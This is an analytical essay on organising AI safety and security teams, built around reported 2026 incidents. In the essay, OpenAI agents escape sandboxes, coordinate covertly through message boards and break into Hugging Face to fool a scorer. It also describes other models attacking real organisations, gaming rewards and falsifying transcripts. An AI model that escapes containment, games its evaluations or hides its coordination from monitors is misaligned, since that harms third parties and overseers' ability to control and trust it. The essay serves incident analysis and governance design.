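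Preparing for a flood and responding to one are complementary, because the people who plan an evacuation learn what the responders will need. The Department of Homeland Security joined FEMA to agencies with a different main goal and then separated preparedness from response. AI developers would make an equivalent mistake if they moved the staff who design misalignment tests into security and left those who can retrain the model elsewhere, with no regular contact between the two groups.

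### The British and American AI institutes

Two government AI bodies have since gone through something similar, although they changed their names and priorities rather than joining a security department. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce with an initial £100 million. From the start, it planned to test for loss of control, among other risks. The US institute, part of NIST, was much smaller, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. Late that year the two jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Their published results covered biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the models' safeguards, so misalignment was not prominent in their joint work even when both had "safety" in their names.

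In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the interior ministry. It named bias and freedom of speech as subjects the institute would drop, but did not name misalignment.

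That July the institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside research into keeping AI systems under control, with about £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. In 2026 it also published work on monitoring AI systems, which matters for misalignment because developers can't correct behaviour they don't notice. This is good evidence that the institute didn't simply neglect misalignment. It doesn't show that the new name helped, because interest in alignment was growing elsewhere too, and a grant fund can grow without the institute hiring more specialists of its own.

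The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in other countries' AI systems. The announcement didn't mention misalignment or loss of control. Wired had already reported in March that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's research partners.

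The word "demonstrable" could have much the same effect as a likelihood score of 1 in a risk register, because nobody can demonstrate a severe loss of control before it happens. Less severe forms of misalignment can still count as demonstrable. In December 2025 the centre published examples of AI agents cheating in tests of their abilities, which is misbehaviour with no outside attacker. Its staff began studying the subject because cheating spoils test results, so they may have less reason to study misbehaviour that doesn't affect those results.

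### Name, mandate or staff

An organisation's name is a poor guide to which of its functions survive. FEMA kept its name while its response teams declined, and the British institute dropped "safety" from its name five months before it launched a fund for alignment research.

The mandate is a somewhat better guide, mainly as a warning. When a body's instructions leave out misalignment, as the American centre's do, its staff will find it harder to justify spending time on the subject. But a broad mandate provides little protection. FEMA remained responsible for every kind of disaster, and the 2002 law creating the Department of Homeland Security included a section intended to preserve the Coast Guard's non-security duties, but neither provision came with enough people or money.

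The number of staff with time and money for the specialist work seems to be the best predictor, although this is based on only a handful of cases. Staffing partly reflects leaders' priorities, so it is more an early sign than a separate cause. It is still useful because it changes before a disaster happens. FEMA officials had described the state of the response teams in writing more than a year before Katrina.

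FEMA's total headcount would not have shown the problem, because the agency still had about 2,500 posts on paper when its national teams had lost at least four-fifths of their members. After a merger at the hypothetical AI developer, the figure to watch is how many of the 12 safety specialists still spend most of their week on misalignment.

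## Incident response when a security breach is also misalignment

A company that merges AI safety into security governance can keep all its safety specialists and still not consult them when something goes wrong. Whether it consults them depends on its incident response, the procedure for handling suspected breaches and failures, which the security department usually runs. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks. OpenAI has since published a detailed account of its response, which makes this the best case available for judging who should handle such incidents.

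### From detection to recovery

Security teams commonly divide incident response into five steps: detect, triage, contain, investigate and recover. In the case of the agent that found an employee's password in an old log file and used it to finish a sales report, a monitoring tool flags an odd login. An on-call analyst then triages the alert, deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and who needs to know. She contains the incident by changing the password and cutting off the agent's access. Investigators work out what the agent opened and how the password got into the log. To recover, the team removes passwords from its logs and switches the agent back on.

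Changing the password would make the company reasonably safe from a thief who had used it, but the company still has an agent that uses passwords it finds. Suppose the agent does something like this once in every 10,000 tasks, and staff give it 50,000 tasks a week. The company should expect about five more incidents a week, and changing one password will prevent few of them.

An alignment investigation has to examine why the model acted as it did, whether its training rewarded the behaviour, and whether other models share the trait. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises a fuller list of questions from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR says investigators should find out how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, whether it tried to deceive people, whether it would have done something worse in other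 circumstances, and whether the planned fixes deal with the cause. To do this, they need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

These questions affect every step of the response.

| Step | Security breach | Extra work if a model misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Watch logins, network traffic and outages | Watch the model's reasoning and actions, even where it breaks no access rule |
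| Triage | Judge the damage and the data at risk | Judge what the behaviour reveals about the model |
| Contain | Block access and replace passwords | Stop other copies, related models and any training that may reward the behaviour |
| Investigate | Find the way in and what the intruder took | Find out why the model did it and which other models would |
| Recover | Repair and restart the systems | Retrain the model or return to an earlier version, then test it again |

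Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) includes an example of the last step. In February 2026 the company saw that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. This behaviour would not have triggered a security alert. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training tasks and resumed from a version that had not yet learned the behaviour.

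### What OpenAI staff saw and did

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to limit what the agents can reach. In May some training tasks depended on files that the agents could not get. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 12 May one agent left a note on an internal service that supplied software packages, asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note and started leaving their own. By 26 May agents had also used the service to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the service as a message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said which team this was or what the team did with the information.

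On 27 June a security tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over the service the day before and kept those rights for more than a week.

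The agents used the service so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs of an administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and told its manufacturer, JFrog, about the flaw. The rebuild also unintentionally wiped the message board. By the usual standards of a security team, the repair was quick and competent, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

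By the end of 8 July the agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on dozens of its servers and downloaded private code. OpenAI did not notice the break-in. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

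OpenAI's security tools raised another alert on 19 July, when agents were attacking the company's own research infrastructure. Responders began stopping the tests that day. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

Containing a model took longer than containing a server. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the model family mainly responsible. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. Staff then found another version of a model in the same family and shut it down on 29 July.

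### The scale of the attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, examined what the agents did. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released publicly.

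The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had worked out within hours how to produce answers to the test, but they believed the scorer would reject answers they had not earned. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, while others refused.

The message board made the incident far more dangerous than it would have been if the same number of agents had worked alone. Suppose each of 20,000 isolated agents has a one in 10,000 chance of escaping its sandbox. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%, but on average only two will escape. If the agents can leave each other messages, one success may be enough for all of them to get out. A responder who treated the board as an untidy use of a software service would have missed the added danger.

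### A security failure or a lack of expertise

The timeline offers considerable support for merging AI safety into security governance. Security tools raised the alerts on 27 June and 19 July, and an outage that a security team would investigate anyway led to the response on 5 July. Taking the service offline, revoking credentials and isolating the network were all security work. An AI safety team with no access to those systems could not have stopped the agents.

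Security specialists have also argued that ordinary good practice would have been enough. WIRED reported that OpenAI had not used long-established isolation measures that might have prevented the attack. Security researcher Jake Williams says in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting the package service and should have added monitoring to catch the next attempt. He calls the omission "nothing short of negligence". Adding that monitoring would not have required a theory of misalignment.

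The case for separate expertise rests on how people interpreted what they saw. OpenAI acknowledges that on 5 and 6 July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, confirmed this in a post that WIRED quotes: "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". His team therefore looked for a software flaw, found one and fixed it.

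That fix could not change what the model had learned. The research agents had been trained while the first message board was available, and they took about a day to find another way to communicate, setting up the second board on 8 July. A training specialist who knew about the first board would have had a reason to ask, before the tests resumed, whether the agents would look for another way.

The alert of 27 June was especially hard to interpret because ExploitGym is a hacking test. An analyst who sees an agent scanning a network during such a test could reasonably think the scanning is part of the test. The evidence against this was that supposedly isolated agents were communicating and were operating in OpenAI's network instead of on their assigned targets. OpenAI hasn't said whether the on-call staff reasoned this way.

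But expertise alone would not have solved the problem, because the leaders had not received the information. The lesson depends on who made the observation in late May. If alignment researchers made it, OpenAI had the right specialists, but their separation from security may have kept the warning from the people who could act on it. That would favour merging. If a security team made it, the people who could act did not recognise what they had found, which would favour separate expertise.

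The events of 27 June weaken both arguments. Responders knew about the message board that day, but eight days later the leaders of incident response still did not. This looks like a failure within incident response, so moving AI safety into or out of the security department might not have fixed it. A written rule that any communication between isolated agents must be reported to a named person might have helped more than either move.

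### What remains unknown

OpenAI has not disclosed which team the on-call staff belonged to, whether anyone advised them, or who received their advice. It has also not explained why people who knew about the message board did not tell Stuckey or other leaders. When WIRED asked, a spokesperson repeated that with hindsight the company could have responded earlier. The technical report also uses "could" about the early signals. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a companion post OpenAI published the same day, instead says these signals "should have triggered an earlier response" and admits weaknesses in how the company escalated them.

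Nobody can prove that a different arrangement would have prevented the attack. On-call staff could have ended the run by stopping ExploitGym on 27 June, but the research model had already learned to communicate this way and might have done it again in the next test. An alignment specialist might have seen the message board as another case of reward hacking, which is common in all frontier models, and let the test continue. Specialists do dismiss valid warnings. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had wrongly rejected some automated warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use for longer. OpenAI missed the signals in May and June, before it merged safety and research in July, so the merger cannot explain why it missed them.

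### Why the agents did it

OpenAI later investigated the causes in training, which a security inquiry would normally leave out. It reviewed millions of records of its models' reasoning and actions, and found that cheating had increased during the training runs behind the main model. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, so training had taught the model that it could succeed by getting around a barrier.

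Unauthorised communication was harder to spot because its overall rate stayed roughly level during one of these training runs, while the more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A dashboard that showed only the total would not have revealed that rise.

The tests contributed too. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents could also work for a very long time, without many of the safeguards that OpenAI applies for customers. In later experiments, the instructions and software from ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, so a safety team that tested only the finished product could have missed the problem.

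More than one model behaved this way. GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access. That model was from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next planned release. Withdrawing only the model that led the first attack would have left others with a similar tendency in use.

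Researchers can test some of these explanations by experiment. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause this kind of behaviour. It does not prove that rewarding cheating was the main cause at OpenAI, and Anthropic warns that cheating in training is not the only source of such problems. Few security departments could design this experiment, but its result affects their decision about whether it is safe to restart a model after fixing the hole it used.

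### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI concluded that agents' behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories" and that responding to it may require alignment, safety, security and training specialists. It is centralising its incident process by adding a protocol for misalignment to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will list behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also set a response for each level of severity and specify which teams must take part.

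The protocol will clarify who can pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Restart approval is directly relevant to what happened on 7 July. If the approver has to know only that the software is fixed, the same mistake could happen again, even under a better-organised process. IANS similarly advises companies to define in advance when an agent's unexpected behaviour counts as an incident, and to investigate before restoring its access. It also recommends comparing activity across agents, since behaviour that looks harmless in one agent's log may no longer look harmless when it appears in a hundred.

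OpenAI has also changed its monitoring. Before the incident it had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, but it did not run them on these tests. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. Serious alerts go to researchers and security staff, who must follow the 30-minute pause rule. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may overstate how well the system would catch something new, because OpenAI improved it after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Still, a monitor built to detect misalignment would apparently have given security staff a warning that their own tools did not.

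The technical report deals mainly with technical lessons. OpenAI said in the introduction that it was "separately continuing to review" how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing. So in late August, the company had a plan for the next incident but was still examining why its staff had not acted on the earlier signals.

### Critics and the limits of outside scrutiny

Some AI safety commentators found OpenAI's explanation too conventional. The company attributed the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The commentators reply that these conditions will keep occurring together. Any large set of training tasks will contain some broken ones, OpenAI trains for persistence because customers want it, and companies increasingly have agents work in groups. A developer that fixes each loophole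 only after a model finds it will always be behind, because the fix doesn't stop the model from looking for others.

This criticism is persuasive about the word "rare", but less fair to the whole plan. OpenAI is also training models to stop or report the problem when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Those measures address the tendency as well as the loophole. It is unclear whether they work in situations unlike this one, and OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may look different.

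Jessica Hebenstreit, a security expert at IANS, objected that OpenAI told other companies to learn from the incident without explaining what they should do. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents.

The METR investigation can settle few of these disputes. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven agreed questions, mostly about the week from 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies, as well as how the behaviour arose in training. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they noted where it had removed anything important to their conclusions.

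Within those limits, the investigators had unusually good access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data. But most transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

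So there is independent evidence about what the agents did that week, but almost none about what OpenAI's staff knew and decided. The account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. It is more believable because it embarrasses the company, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked whether it is complete.

### Who found the other incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted other developers to look at their own tests, and several found similar cases. The table also includes an earlier OpenAI incident that became public in September.

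| Incident in 2026 | Who found or reported it | How the developer classified it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face found the breach; OpenAI's security tools led it to its own agents | A security incident, then also misalignment |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki, May | Outside researchers | No public account before the press reported it |
| Three incidents with Anthropic's Claude models, from April | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | Mainly an operational failure, then also misalignment |
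| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January | Anthropic, while preparing data for METR | Part of an alignment assessment |
| Claude Mythos 5 in a British government test | UK AI Security Institute | Operational failure and misalignment |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular, a testing contractor | A contractor's error |

In the wiki case, according to The Next Web, researchers found more than 15,000 edits on a German site for programmers and traced them to OpenAI agents, which were using the site to share ways of cheating and getting round restrictions. No automated monitoring had caught this. OpenAI officials had known for weeks before Reuters reported it on 4 September. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company confirmed it only after the Reuters report. The site's owners could not have learned from OpenAI's technical report that something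 similar had happened to them.

Anthropic found its first three cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It began the review on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise. The two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed. Anthropic later reported that it had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. An organisation that relies on alerts and complaints will therefore undercount such incidents, and even a search of its records may miss some.

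The classification of the first three incidents changed within a month. A testing contractor, Irregular, had left internet access open by mistake, while Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no access. On 30 July Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. This was a reasonable first reading, since the models had been told to attack a target and had reason to treat everything they encountered as simulated.

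But the three models responded differently when they saw signs that the systems were real. One carried on, another noticed that it might be attacking the real internet but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and the most recent stopped. A security team would have found and closed the same open connection in every case, however the model had responded. By 31 August Anthropic had concluded that the incidents also involved two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It now pointed out that better containment does not explain why a model acted as it did.

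The distinction is clearer in the British case, where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took unauthorised actions online. A connection left open by accident or a failed sandbox could not explain those actions, so the obvious thing to investigate was the model's behaviour.

Meta's case involved the same contractor. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that Meta blamed an error by its testing partner for giving the model internet access. According to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, Irregular told Meta about the breach. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta could detect such behaviour as it happened, and how it decides to reduce a model's safeguards for a test. Irregular said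 that no sandbox escape had occurred and that no issues remained open. That may well be true of the network settings, but after Anthropic traced its own incidents to the same testing environment, it took another month to decide that its models were part of the problem.

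## Sharing some functions and keeping others separate

An incident like the one at Hugging Face calls for both security staff and alignment specialists, but they can work in separate departments. Makers of industrial equipment and cars have dealt with a similar problem since they began connecting their products to networks. One engineer may protect a valve or a brake from accidental failure while another protects it from attack, and the standards for these industries call for the two to coordinate.

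### Two standards for one machine

In factories, IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as one that closes a valve when pressure gets too high. IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also published TR 63069, which gives guidance on using the two together. CENELEC, Europe's electrical standards body, adopted it as *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020). The guidance began with the question of whether to manage safety and security "in cooperation, integrated, or separate system". It treats the safety and security risk assessments as two parts of a higher-level assessment and adds an analysis of trade-offs.

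Cars have a similar pair of standards. *Towards Effective Safety and Cybersecurity Co-engineering in Critical Domains* (Babeshko, Illiashenko and Di Giandomenico, 2023) explains that ISO 26262 covers the harm a malfunctioning car could do to its surroundings, while ISO/SAE 21434 covers outside threats to the car. Each standard requires carmakers to set up communication between safety and cybersecurity. But according to the paper, standards of this kind usually specify when the two disciplines should coordinate without giving a detailed method.

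*TOMSAC* (Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for cars in which the safety, security and development teams keep their own processes but meet at seven fixed points. They agree on roles at the start, then on goals, then on protective measures, and meet four more times as the design becomes more detailed. Before they settle on measures, the safety and security teams each mark which of the other's measures might violate their own requirements.

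The main example is a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together and brake on a signal from the leader. Encrypting the signal makes it harder to forge but also delays it. With a delay of 20 milliseconds at 25 metres per second, the next vehicle travels another half metre before it reacts. A security team working alone might never learn that this distance matters. The teams could choose lighter encryption, buy faster hardware or send braking signals ahead of less urgent data.

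In *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)*, Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020) call this general approach "independent co-assurance", in which safety and security stay separate but give each other specific information at agreed times. They want to keep them apart partly because the two disciplines work differently. Safety engineers usually define a machine's operating conditions strictly and expect their case for its safety to hold until something major changes, whereas security staff must respond whenever someone finds a new vulnerability.

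AI safety resembles security in its pace of change, because a developer may change its models every few months. Pace is therefore a weak reason to separate the two at an AI developer, and the difference in expertise is a stronger one.

A clean division also depends on assumptions that someone has to check. The safety specification from the OPC Foundation, an industrial communication standards body, contains no security requirements. It assumes that the underlying technology is secure enough and calls for a threat analysis of the finished system. If the company that builds the system skips that analysis, nobody has covered security. Similarly, an AI safety team that tests a model assumes nobody will alter the weights before release, which would make its results unreliable. The security team should confirm that the released model is the one that passed the tests.

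### A door that must open and stay locked

The standard example of a conflict between safety and security is a door that may trap people in a fire if it is locked and lets a burglar walk in if it is unlocked. In *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) wrote both requirements into a formal model. They could satisfy both only by assuming that a fire and a burglary never happen at the same time, which they considered unrealistic.

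In many buildings, a door that opens freely from the inside but needs a key from the outside satisfies both the fire rule, which is about leaving, and the burglary rule, which is about entering. If the fire engineer asks only for "unlocked" and the security manager only for "locked", they may miss this solution. ANSI's *Locked Doors* says the American Life Safety Code requires an exit that people can use without keys, tools or special knowledge. It cites the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire of 1911, which killed 146 workers, as an example of the danger of locked doors.

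The conflict is harder to resolve where security also means keeping people in, as in a shop that wants to stop thieves from leaving. The owner could lock the exit and have the fire alarm release it, but Kolb and colleagues point out that an intruder can set off the alarm to open the door. American building rules prohibit this arrangement in many buildings anyway, according to the engineering firm Coffman. They do allow locks that delay the door's opening for a short time, as long as the locks release at once when the building's fire system detects a fire. This compromise gives up some safety and some security, because people who leave before the system detects a fire have to wait, and a determined thief still gets out.

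An AI developer could face a similar conflict over its logs. After an agent uses a password it found in an old log file, the security team wants to delete every password from the logs, but the safety team wants complete transcripts to see exactly what the agent read before it acted. The developer could change the passwords immediately, remove the old ones from the ordinary logs, and keep one complete copy of the logs that only named investigators can open.

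Some conflicts go unnoticed until a disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines strengthened cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out and crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. FlightGlobal reported that Europe's aviation safety agency later acknowledged that the risk of someone misusing the manual lock from inside "was not fully assessed". According to Euronews (2016), French investigators did not recommend changing the door rules because they thought no system could prevent threats from both sides of the door. The European agency instead recommended keeping two people in the cockpit.

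A control designed to stop outsiders can make an insider more dangerous. A developer that gives a security agent the power to lock accounts should ask whether the agent could lock out the people trying to stop it. An AI safety specialist is more likely to ask that question, so a specialist should review such controls before they go live.

### What reviews of joint analysis found

Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for analysing safety and security together, but have seldom tested whether these work better than separate analyses. *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, a review by Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević, narrowed 13,711 search results to 33 relevant papers from 2012 to 2017. Twenty-six proposed a single analysis, and seven proposed parallel analyses that the teams then reconcile. Fifteen papers supported their method with a case study, twelve with an example, five with only a sketch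 of the idea, and just one with an empirical study.

Lisova and colleagues see drawbacks both in analyzing safety and security in parallel and in combining them in a single analysis. Parallel analyses are easier to introduce but may take many rounds to reconcile. A single analysis avoids some of those rounds, but it is more complex and may take longer than two separate ones. The researchers also question whether a single analysis finds hazards and vulnerabilities as well as specialist methods do. The answer would be the most useful thing to know when deciding whether to merge AI safety into security.

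Kolb and colleagues compared 14 methods and found no large case studies. Most of the methods combined existing safety and security diagrams without adding a way to show how the two interact. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite a survey of 68 methods in which 49 had no procedure for resolving conflicts. They also cite a 1999 paper in which Eames and Moffett concluded that unifying safety and security risk analysis is inappropriate in most situations.

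Savings are uncertain too. Babeshko and colleagues list efficient use of staff and time among the benefits of joint work, but report that nobody has confirmed in practice that it reduces effort or cost. *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a review of 213 publications, found that researchers study conflicts between safety and security far more than the ways the two help each other. The literature may therefore make cooperation look less rewarding than it is.

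Companies have also been slow to coordinate. A 2018 European survey, summarised by Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, found that most automotive organisations did not actively consider how their safety and security requirements affected each other. ISO/SAE 21434 came out three years later, so practice may have improved. These industries show that two disciplines can work on one product without merging, but not that this prevents more accidents than a merger would.

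### Which functions to share

The following division is a proposal based on evidence from industry, government agencies and AI developers. No organisation has tested it as a whole. "Share" means one team does the work for both security and AI safety, "separate" means AI safety specialists control their own part, and "joint" means both teams must take part.

| Function | Arrangement | Why |
|---|---|---|
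| Asset inventory | Share; security runs it | Both teams need to know which models and agents exist and what they can reach |
| Access control | Share; security runs it | The same limits restrict a thief and a misaligned agent |
| Logging | Share the system; agree jointly on what to keep | Security needs network activity, while safety also needs the model's reasoning |
| Risk criteria | Separate, but reported side by side | A common score can hide a rare catastrophe |
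| Behavioural testing | Separate | It requires knowledge of how training shapes a model |
| Incident triage | Joint | An alert may be a break-in, misalignment or both |
| Release decisions | Joint; either head can block | A model can pass the security review and still be misaligned |
| Audit | Share scheduling and document checks; use separate specialists | A security auditor may not recognise a weak test for misalignment |

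Security and AI safety teams have the most reason to share the agent inventory and access control. If each team kept its own list of agents, each would miss some, and two sets of permissions could contradict each other. AI safety staff still need input, because the inventory should record which model each agent runs on and which other models came from the same training, so that a responder who finds a bad trait in one model can locate the related ones.

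Risk criteria are harder to share because the two fields calculate risk differently. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) gives safety risk as likelihood times severity, and security risk as a combination of threat, access and several kinds of impact. The two fields can get different answers even from the same simple diagram. If a lock can fail in two independent ways, each with a 10% chance, a safety analyst calculates the chance that either happens, which is 19%. As Kolb and colleagues explain, a security analyst usually assumes that the attacker will choose the best route, and so uses the highest single probability, 10%. Assessing misalignment may require both calculations, because a model can run into one weakness by accident and deliberately search for another.

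The board still has to compare risks when it divides the budget, but it can do so without a common score. One page could show the expected loss from phishing, the evidence on misalignment, and what another $1 million would buy in each area.

### A design for the invented developer

At the developer with 600 employees, the chief information security officer would keep the 40 security staff, and a head of AI safety would lead the 12 specialists. Both would report to the chief executive. The security officer would control the inventory, permissions, logging system and incident desk. The head of AI safety would control the misalignment tests, the thresholds for acting on their results, and a budget that nobody else could spend. The research department would remain responsible for training models, including training them to behave well.

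The incident desk would always have an AI safety specialist on call. If six of the 12 took turns, each would be on call one week in six, which is manageable but leaves little slack for illness or departures. Two security engineers would spend part of each week helping the specialists build realistic tests.

Either head could stop a test, a training run or a release alone. Four decisions would need the approval of both:

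- releasing a new model
- restarting a model or agent after an alignment incident
- giving agents a new kind of powerful permission
- exempting any agent from monitoring

Suppose the security team has changed the stolen password and cleaned the logs, and the security officer wants to switch the sales-report agent back on. The specialists run the agent through 200 staged tasks in which it can access a password, and it uses the password in six. The head of AI safety refuses to approve the restart, so the agent stays off. The security officer and the head of AI safety have two working days to agree on a compromise, such as letting the agent read only the two databases it needs.

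If they can't agree, each writes a page for the chief executive, who decides within two more days. If the chief executive overrules either of them, both pages go to the board's risk committee before the agent restarts, and the committee can keep it off. The head of AI safety can also contact the committee's chair at any time, without asking permission.

A week's delay hardly matters for a sales report, but it would cost $1.4 million for a training run that uses $200,000 of computing power a day. The developer should therefore set much shorter deadlines for training. It should not let a paused run resume automatically when a deadline passes, because managers could then get the run restarted just by waiting.

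Two vetoes also mean more false alarms. If each head wrongly blocks 5% of safe releases, and their mistakes are independent, together they will block almost 10% of them. Cautious executives may block even more, since blocking a release makes them less likely to be blamed for a disaster. The board could limit this by requiring written reasons for each veto and reviewing them once a year. It should be wary of setting a target for fewer vetoes, because that would discourage justified ones too.

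### A design for a hospital without AI safety staff

A separate AI safety department would probably be wasteful for a hospital that uses three AI tools and trains no models. Two specialists might cost $400,000 a year and have little to do most weeks. They could not retrain the supplier's model, and they might struggle to keep up their skills. The hospital would do better to have its security department do most of the work and buy the rest.

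The security chief would keep the list of AI tools, limit what each can access, store the logs and receive the first report of anything odd. A senior doctor would be responsible for testing the tools' medical behaviour. Either could switch a tool off. The chief executive would put one of them in charge of AI risk as a whole, so that someone is responsible for problems that are neither clearly medical nor clearly technical.

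The doctor could write 50 fictional patient records, each with an allergy that the AI assistant must include in its summary. If the assistant omits allergies 5% of the time, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 tests will reveal it. The hospital should run the tests again whenever the supplier changes the model, because an update that improves most summaries could make a few worse.

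These tests would not show whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The hospital has to rely on the supplier for that information, so the contract matters more than how the hospital organises its own teams. The contract should require the supplier to share its misalignment test results and give notice before changing the model. The hospital could also retain an outside specialist for ten days a year, or share one with other hospitals, to read those results and help with incidents.

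This arrangement suits an assistant whose summaries a doctor checks. It would not be enough if the hospital let agents order drugs or change equipment settings without approval. The hospital should then hire a specialist or require a person to approve such actions before they affect a patient.

### What separation costs

Separation duplicates some work even when it succeeds. The invented developer would review the risks of every release twice, and some of the questions would be the same. If each review took ten days of staff time and three of those days repeated work from the other review, a developer with six releases a year would waste 18 days. Sharing one description of each model between the two teams would remove most of that duplication.

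Gaps between the teams' responsibilities are more dangerous. When an agent behaves oddly but doesn't set off a security alarm, the security and safety teams may each leave it to the other, so the developer needs to make one team responsible by default. The incident desk could handle every unexplained event until another team accepts it in writing, and it would not close a case involving a model until a safety specialist had looked at it.

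Isolation develops more slowly. A small team with its own manager can lose touch with the people who build the models, as NASA's safety engineers did. Its members may stop hearing about new projects, or write tests for last year's systems. They also have few opportunities for promotion. The developer could seat specialists with the training teams, as Hopkins suggests, and let staff work in the other department for six months without losing their positions.

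A company with only two or three AI safety specialists may find these costs too high. It could put them in the security department but keep their decisions separate by protecting their budget, their tests and their right to go directly to the board.

### Checks for the first year

A company can look for dilution well before a disaster. The checks below are also a synthesis, and their warning levels are illustrative starting points for the invented developer.

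| Check | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist posts | People who spend most of their week on misalignment | Fewer than 11 of 12 for six months |
| Share of budget | Money and computing power actually spent on misalignment, as a share of combined safety and security spending | A fall of more than a fifth in a year |
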